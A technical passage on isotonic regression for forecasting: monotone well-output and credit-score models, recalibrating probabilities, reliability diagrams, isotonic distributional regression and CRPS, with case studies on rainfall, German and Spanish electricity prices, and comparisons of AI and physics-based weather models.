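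Abraha and Lucet argue that a forecast that rises anywhere cannot be used to schedule the closure of an oil or gas well. That claim is too strong for the tiny rises in their forecasts, because an operator could use the first date on which output falls below the level that covers costs. A monotone curve does avoid the need for a rule to choose between dates, because it crosses this level only once.

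Isotonic regression makes any model's forecasts monotone with little computation. The monotone PatchTST forecasts had a lower squared error than Abraha and Lucet's diffusion model in all three regions. On the Pennsylvania data, training and running the five PatchTST models took 20 minutes, compared with 243 minutes for the five diffusion models. The diffusion model, however, produces a range of possible curves for each well, which a single corrected forecast does not.

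Correcting the output works only when the forecaster has all the forecasts to compare, as with successive months of one well. A lender scores applicants one at a time and can't reorder their scores afterwards, so the constraint has to be part of the model. A penalty during training is not enough, since Tan's penalised networks still violated monotonicity in 25 to 49% of the targeted tests.

Tan argues that when a score must be monotone, the useful comparison is with other monotone models, because nobody may use an unconstrained one. On Tan's simulated data, the monotone recurrent network and monotone boosted trees with hand-made summaries of past exposure were about equally accurate when the summaries suited the data. When the influence of past exposure faded at a rate that a fixed set of summaries did not cover, the network's AUC was up to 0.019 higher. The network never beat the best hand-made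 alternative by more than 0.004.

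## Isotonic regression for calibrating forecasts and predicting distributions

A monotone relationship is much less doubtful when the predictor is itself a forecast than when it is, for example, a financial ratio used to predict bankruptcy. If a model gives a higher chance of rain for Tuesday than for Monday, rain should be more likely on Tuesday, even if both probabilities are too high. Using only this assumption, isotonic regression can turn past forecasts and outcomes into corrected probabilities. It can also produce a full predictive distribution, with one fit for each possible value of the outcome.

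### Recalibrating probabilities

A probability forecast is calibrated if the event happens as often as the forecast implies, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. To recalibrate a forecast, the analyst takes past cases that played no part in training the model and sorts them by stated probability. The outcomes, 1 for yes and 0 for no, then go through the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Eight days of rain forecasts might look like this:

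| Stated probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling merges the second, third and fourth days, then the fifth and sixth, then the last two. Each recalibrated probability is the share of rainy days in its block. A future forecast of 0.3 becomes 1/3, and one of 0.7 becomes 0.75 if the analyst interpolates between the recalibrated probabilities for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8.

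Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two forecasts, though it can make them equal. It can therefore correct a model that is systematically too confident, but not one that ranks the days badly.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability, and points far from the diagonal indicate miscalibration. If nearly every forecast has a different value, the analyst has to group them, and the diagram depends on the grouping. For example, splitting eight days of rain forecasts into two groups of four gives rain frequencies of 0.25 and 0.75, against average forecasts of 0.25 and 0.7, so the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Splitting the same eight days into four groups of two gives frequencies of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, against average forecasts of 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85, and the diagram looks erratic.

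Isotonic regression removes this choice because the data determine the blocks. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, describe a 2021 method by Dimitriadis and co-authors, called CORP, that uses the recalibrated probabilities in this way. It also splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

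Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the event's overall frequency. That frequency is 0.5 here, so uncertainty is 0.25. Discrimination is uncertainty minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts, and miscalibration is the score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones. For the eight days, the original forecasts score 0.195 and the recalibrated ones 0.146, so miscalibration is 0.049 and discrimination is 0.104, which gives 0.195 = 0.049 − 0.104 + 0.25.

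### Why recalibration overfits small samples

The recalibrated forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly on the data used to fit them, because each value is the mean of its block. This match is weak evidence that they will be calibrated on new cases. In the example, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 both became 1 based on only two rainy days.

More data does not remove the problem at the ends of an isotonic fit. If the true chance of rain on the day with the highest forecast is 80%, the last fitted value is exactly 1 in 80% of samples, whatever their size. Some scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, give an infinite penalty when an event forecast as certain does not happen. The simplest protection is to keep the probabilities within limits, for example between 1% and 99%.

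The size of the overfitting is easy to calculate when the forecasts carry no information. Suppose every outcome has a 50% chance, whatever the forecast. The formula for the risk of an isotonic fit to a constant truth also holds for independent yes-or-no outcomes, and it gives these expected Brier scores:

| Cases | On the data used for fitting | On new outcomes | Always stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
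| 8 | 0.165 | 0.335 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.25 |

With eight cases, recalibration appears to improve the forecasts by a third but actually makes them a third worse. The same effect inflates the miscalibration term in a reliability diagram built from few cases. Eight perfectly calibrated forecasts close to 50% would show an average miscalibration of about 0.085 instead of zero. A smooth curve with two coefficients is usually safer for small samples, although it cannot correct errors that don't follow its shape.

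### How many distinct values the fit can take

Recalibration works better out of sample if the blocks are large, so that there are fewer distinct fitted values. With yes-or-no outcomes, the number of distinct values is limited because the mean of a block of b outcomes is a fraction a/b, and few fractions have small denominators. The values 0 and 1 require at least one observation each, 1/2 requires two, 1/3 and 2/3 require three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 require four each. These add up to 18, so 18 observations can produce at most seven distinct values.

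Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, found the exact maximum for every sample size. For large n it is about

$$\frac{3}{(4\pi^2)^{1/3}}\,n^{2/3}\approx 0.88\,n^{2/3}$$

With binary outcomes, isotonic regression produces at most 89 distinct values from 1,000 observations and about 410 from 10,000. An earlier bound by Dimitriadis and co-authors was $3n^{2/3}$, or 300 values for 1,000 observations. Typical data produce far fewer. Rossellini and colleagues expect a number of order $n^{1/3}$ when the observations are independent.

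Rossellini and colleagues prove that the difference between the exact maximum and $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ is at most of order $n^{1/3}\log n$, and conjecture that it is about $n^{1/6}$. They note that the Riemann hypothesis gives tighter bounds on a related sum. The hypothesis was unproved when they wrote the paper in July 2026, but a proof found with AI came in November 2026, so those bounds no longer depend on an assumption. The paper does not prove that they imply the $n^{1/6}$ term, which remains a conjecture. For forecasters the question is already settled, because a computer check showed that the maximum exceeds $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ by at most $0.63\,n^{1/6}$ for every n up to 2 × 10²³. For 10,000 observations, that is fewer than three values.

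The ceiling also leads to a guarantee for new cases. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a recalibrated probability and the true frequency of the event among cases that receive that probability. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for independent cases from any one distribution, this error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log n}$, even if the true relation is not monotone. The guarantee requires each new forecast to take the value of one of the blocks, so it does not cover interpolation between blocks.

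The theorem gives little practical assurance. If we set the number of values to its maximum and ask for 95% confidence, the explicit bound stays above 1, the largest possible error, until the sample exceeds a billion cases. Rossellini and colleagues consider the theorem loose and expect a rate of $n^{-1/3}$ when the true relation is monotone.

### From one probability to a whole distribution

Users of forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or prices often need to know how likely different values are. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, estimate these probabilities by recording, for each threshold z, whether each outcome was at most z. If higher predictor values go with higher outcomes, the probability of an outcome at or below z should not rise as the predictor increases, so the method fits a decreasing isotonic regression to the yes-or-no data at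 each threshold.

The five observations (1, 6, 4, 2, 7) have five thresholds at which the answers change:

| Threshold z | Is y at most z? (x = 1 to 5) | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Each column of fitted probabilities is a distribution. At x = 2, 3 and 4, the outcomes 2, 4 and 6 each have probability one third. At x = 1 and x = 5, a single outcome has all the probability, which again shows overfitting at the ends.

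The separate fits always combine into valid distributions, because the fitted probabilities never fall as the threshold z rises. Raising z can only change an outcome from 0 to 1, and raising an outcome never lowers an isotonic fit.

The distributions also give the isotonic quantile fits. The 90% quantile is 6 for the middle three observations, as in the earlier quantile fit. The mean of each distribution, however, need not equal the ordinary isotonic fit. The two agree for the five points, but for the observations (3, 0, 2) the isotonic fit is (1.5, 1.5, 2), while the distributions have means of 1.33, 1.33 and 2.33.

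For a new predictor value between two observed ones, the forecaster can interpolate between the neighbouring distributions. At x = 4.5, the outcomes 2, 4 and 6 then each have probability one sixth, and 7 has probability one half. Outside the range of observed predictor values, the usual choice is to repeat the nearest distribution, so the forecast at x = 6 is 7 with certainty. These forecasts cannot give probability to an outcome above the largest one in the training data.

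The method is especially natural when the predictor is a single-valued forecast of the outcome. Walz and co-authors named this case EasyUQ, short for easy uncertainty quantification. It needs only past forecasts and their outcomes, so it works even without access to the model that produced the forecasts.

### Why it minimises the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a predictive distribution F when the outcome is y:

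$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error if F puts all its probability on one value.

The integrand is a Brier score for one threshold. Averaging over the n observations gives

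$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\text{CRPS}(F_i,y_i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(F_i(z)-\mathbf 1\{y_i\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

At each threshold z, isotonic regression minimizes the sum of squares under a decreasing order constraint. No other ordered distributions can have a smaller sum at any threshold, so none can have a smaller integral. For the five points, the mean CRPS is 0.53, compared with 0.8 for the single-valued fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7).

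The same argument works if some thresholds are weighted more than others, because the fit is already the best at each threshold. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting prove that the fit is optimal for a wide class of other scores, including the standard losses for quantiles. Arnold and colleagues use the method to split the CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, as isotonic regression does for the Brier score.

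*Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves that, with one predictor, the average CRPS error relative to the true distributions falls as $n^{-2/3}$, the same rate as for an ordinary isotonic fit. A simulation by Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting agrees well with this. With a smooth true relation, the mean CRPS on new data exceeded that of the true distributions by 0.088 with 500 training observations and by 0.019 with 4,000. The excess therefore fell by a factor of 4.6, compared with 4 under the $n^{-2/3}$ rate.

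Three of the four rival methods were more accurate than isotonic distributional regression at every sample size when the relation was smooth. When the relation had a jump, isotonic distributional regression beat all four once it had 2,000 observations.

The method orders distributions from low to high, so it cannot represent two situations with the same typical outcome but different uncertainty. If a weather model forecasts 5 mm of rain on both a stable day and a stormy one, the method assigns both days the same distribution.

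Isotonic distributional regression needs a modified form when the analyst observes outcomes only in part. If a machine is still running when a study ends, for example, the analyst knows only that its lifetime exceeds the time observed. In *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression (S-IDR)*, Bladt, Henzi and colleagues (2026) extend the method to such data and provide packages in R, Python and Rust.

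### Computing cost

With n distinct outcomes, there are n isotonic regressions, one per threshold. Once the data are sorted, pooling takes O(n) steps per regression, so the total is O(n²). Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting give O(n² log n) for a naive implementation.

If all outcomes differ, moving to the next threshold changes the binary response for only one observation. The faster algorithm by Henzi, Mösching and Dümbgen therefore updates the previous fit instead of starting again. On 10,000 simulated observations, it took 1.1 seconds, compared with 11.7 seconds for the naive program. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting give its running time as O(n log n), but that applies to favourable data. A single update can take O(n) steps, so the proved bound for all n updates is still O(n²).

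Averaging the fits to many small subsamples also saves time. With 100 subsamples of 1,000 observations each, the naive program took 9.9 seconds, or 1.8 seconds on eight processor cores. The average was smoother and closer to the true distributions than the fit to all 10,000 observations.

With several predictors the order is only partial, so the shortcut no longer applies. Henzi, Mösching and Dümbgen suggest that their results could speed up the splitting algorithm for partial orders, but leave this to further research. The existing software uses a general solver to solve one quadratic programme per threshold, starting from the solution for the previous threshold. If each fit took the 11 seconds that Kyng and colleagues' program needed for a grid of 5,000 cells, 5,000 thresholds would take about 15 hours. There are far fewer thresholds when outcomes repeat, as with rainfall recorded in whole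 millimetres.

### Rain at four airports

Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting tested the method on 24-hour rainfall at airports in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. The predictors came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its weather model 52 times with slightly different settings. The fit used three predictors: the high-resolution run, the control run and the mean of the other 50. It required the predicted rainfall distribution to shift upward when all three rose. The test covered 2015 and 2016, about 700 days per airport, with forecasts one to five days ahead. Each forecast used only the data available at the time, which covered about 1,500 to 3,000 days.

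Isotonic distributional regression was compared with three methods that meteorologists had designed for rainfall. One of these, a form of logistic regression, had the lowest CRPS, but isotonic distributional regression had similar scores, which were often better than those of another of the three. Isotonic distributional regression also tended to beat two of the three at forecasting the probability of any rain.

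Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting attribute the method's weaker results for rainfall amounts to two causes. It could not predict more rain than the training data contained, and it did not use the spread of the 50 runs, which indicates how uncertain the weather is. They recommend the method as a benchmark because the choice of order is its only setting to tune.

### Electricity prices in Germany and Spain

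In day-ahead electricity markets, an auction sets the price for each hour of the next day. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) compares ways to turn single-valued price forecasts into distributions. They tested the methods on prices from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2023, refitting each one daily on the previous 28 to 182 days, separately for each hour.

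They compared isotonic distributional regression with two established methods. Conformal prediction, in its basic form, puts an interval of fixed width around the forecast, wide enough to have contained the required share of past errors. Quantile regression averaging predicts each percentile of the price as a linear function of one or more forecasts, in this study of their average. The CRPS values, in euros per megawatt-hour, were:

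| Market and period | Conformal prediction | Quantile regression averaging | Isotonic distributional regression | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.369 | 1.350 | 1.422 | 1.310 |
| Germany, 2021 | 4.399 | 4.189 | 4.389 | 3.970 |
| Germany, 2022 | 10.864 | 10.651 | 10.926 | 10.199 |
| Germany, 2023 | 4.582 | 4.422 | 4.336 | 4.215 |
| Spain, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.014 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.938 |
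| Spain, 2021 | 4.208 | 4.034 | 4.179 | 3.832 |
| Spain, 2022 | 7.371 | 7.136 | 7.268 | 6.983 |
| Spain, 2023 | 4.699 | 4.723 | 4.361 | 4.369 |

These values omit a factor of 2, so they are half the CRPS defined above. On its own, isotonic distributional regression beat conformal prediction in six of the eight cases but lost to quantile regression averaging in six. In four cases it did worse than a simple normal distribution around the forecast.

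The average of the three was the best in seven cases, with a CRPS 2 to 8% below that of quantile regression averaging. Averaging any two methods did worse than averaging all three. Lipiecki and colleagues measured each method's contribution with Shapley values, which average the improvement from adding a method over all the combinations it could join. Isotonic distributional regression had the largest value in both markets. A method with a mediocre score can help most in an average if its errors differ from the others'. The isotonic distributions can change shape freely with the forecast, whereas the other two methods assume a fixed width or a straight line.

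The small samples probably explain much of the weakness. A distribution fitted to 28 days is based on few outcomes and gives no probability to any price above the highest of them. This upper limit matters when prices reach new records, as they did in 2021. In Germany that year, the method scored 20% worse than quantile regression averaging on the twenty most extreme percentiles.

On a server with 64 processor cores, all the isotonic fits for a test covering four and a half years took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for quantile regression averaging.

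### A monotone version of quantile regression averaging

In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) call the earlier results of isotonic distributional regression disappointing and write that both established methods outperformed it. The 2024 results contradict this for conformal prediction. Besides reporting six lower scores for the isotonic forecasts, Lipiecki and colleagues ran a statistical test over the whole period and found them significantly more accurate than the conformal ones in both markets.

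The new study used 25 neural networks to forecast German prices from 2020 to 2024, with 364 days of past forecasts for each fit. Ordinary quantile regression averaging gives each of the 25 forecasts its own coefficient, which may be negative. A percentile can then fall when one of the forecasts rises. Lipiecki and Uniejewski require all these coefficients to be zero or positive, which is enough to make a linear function monotone in every forecast. They compared this with the Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and needs a tuned penalty. The CRPS values, again without the factor of 2, were:

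| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 1.547 | 4.529 | 11.314 | 5.697 | 7.774 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 1.582 | 4.681 | 11.428 | 5.023 | 7.779 |
| Quantile regression, 25 forecasts | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 |
| Quantile regression, mean forecast | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 |
| Quantile regression, 25 forecasts, Lasso | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 |
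| Quantile regression, 25 forecasts, no negative coefficients | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 |

In these data, conformal prediction beat isotonic distributional regression in four of the five years, by at most about 3%. In 2023, the isotonic method performed best of all the methods.

The third and last rows compare two models that differ only in a monotonicity constraint, and such paired tests on later data are rare. The constraint reduced the CRPS by 4 to 10% in every year. The 25 networks differ only through randomness in their training, so their forecasts are nearly the same. An unconstrained regression can fit noise by giving some of them large positive coefficients and others large negative ones. The constraint prevents this, and it set about 86% of the coefficients to exactly zero. A correct sign restriction helped this noisy linear model, as it did with stock returns.

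The monotone version was about as accurate as the Lasso version and much faster. It took about 20 seconds to produce one day's forecasts on a single processor thread, compared with 600 seconds for the Lasso version, 30 seconds for the unconstrained regression and 0.1 seconds for isotonic distributional regression.

### Comparing AI and physics-based weather models

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) use isotonic distributional regression to evaluate models rather than to issue forecasts in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They compare three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Each model gives a single value for each of temperature, wind speed, air pressure and rainfall, except that Pangu-Weather does not forecast rainfall.

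Root mean squared error arguably favours AI models, because their developers train them to minimise squared error, while the physics-based model is not designed to minimise it. Biegert and colleagues therefore follow a proposal by Gneiting and co-authors and use EasyUQ to convert every model's output into distributions before comparing the CRPS. The conversion uses only the order of a model's forecasts, so always being two degrees too warm does not worsen a model's score.

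Biegert and colleagues used forecasts from 1 January to 16 December 2020 for 29,040 points around the globe, up to ten days ahead. For each variable, grid point and lead time, they fitted the distributions to 702 pairs of forecast and outcome, then scored them on the same pairs. To focus on extremes, they counted only the part of the CRPS beyond a high or low threshold. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed with the threshold. The reference data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the AI models had been trained on its earlier years. The results were broadly similar when ECMWF's operational analyses were the reference instead.

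The resulting score, the potential CRPS, measures how good a model's forecasts could be after ideal recalibration. Nobody could have issued these recalibrated forecasts in advance, because the fit uses the outcomes it is scored on. By construction, the score can never be worse than that of always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes. With 702 independent cases, even useless forecasts would show an average skill of about 0.9%, and weather that persists from one forecast to the next makes this bias larger. The overfitting affects all the models similarly, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their skill levels. To get usable distributions, a forecaster has to fit the method on past cases and apply it to later ones, as in the rainfall and price tests.
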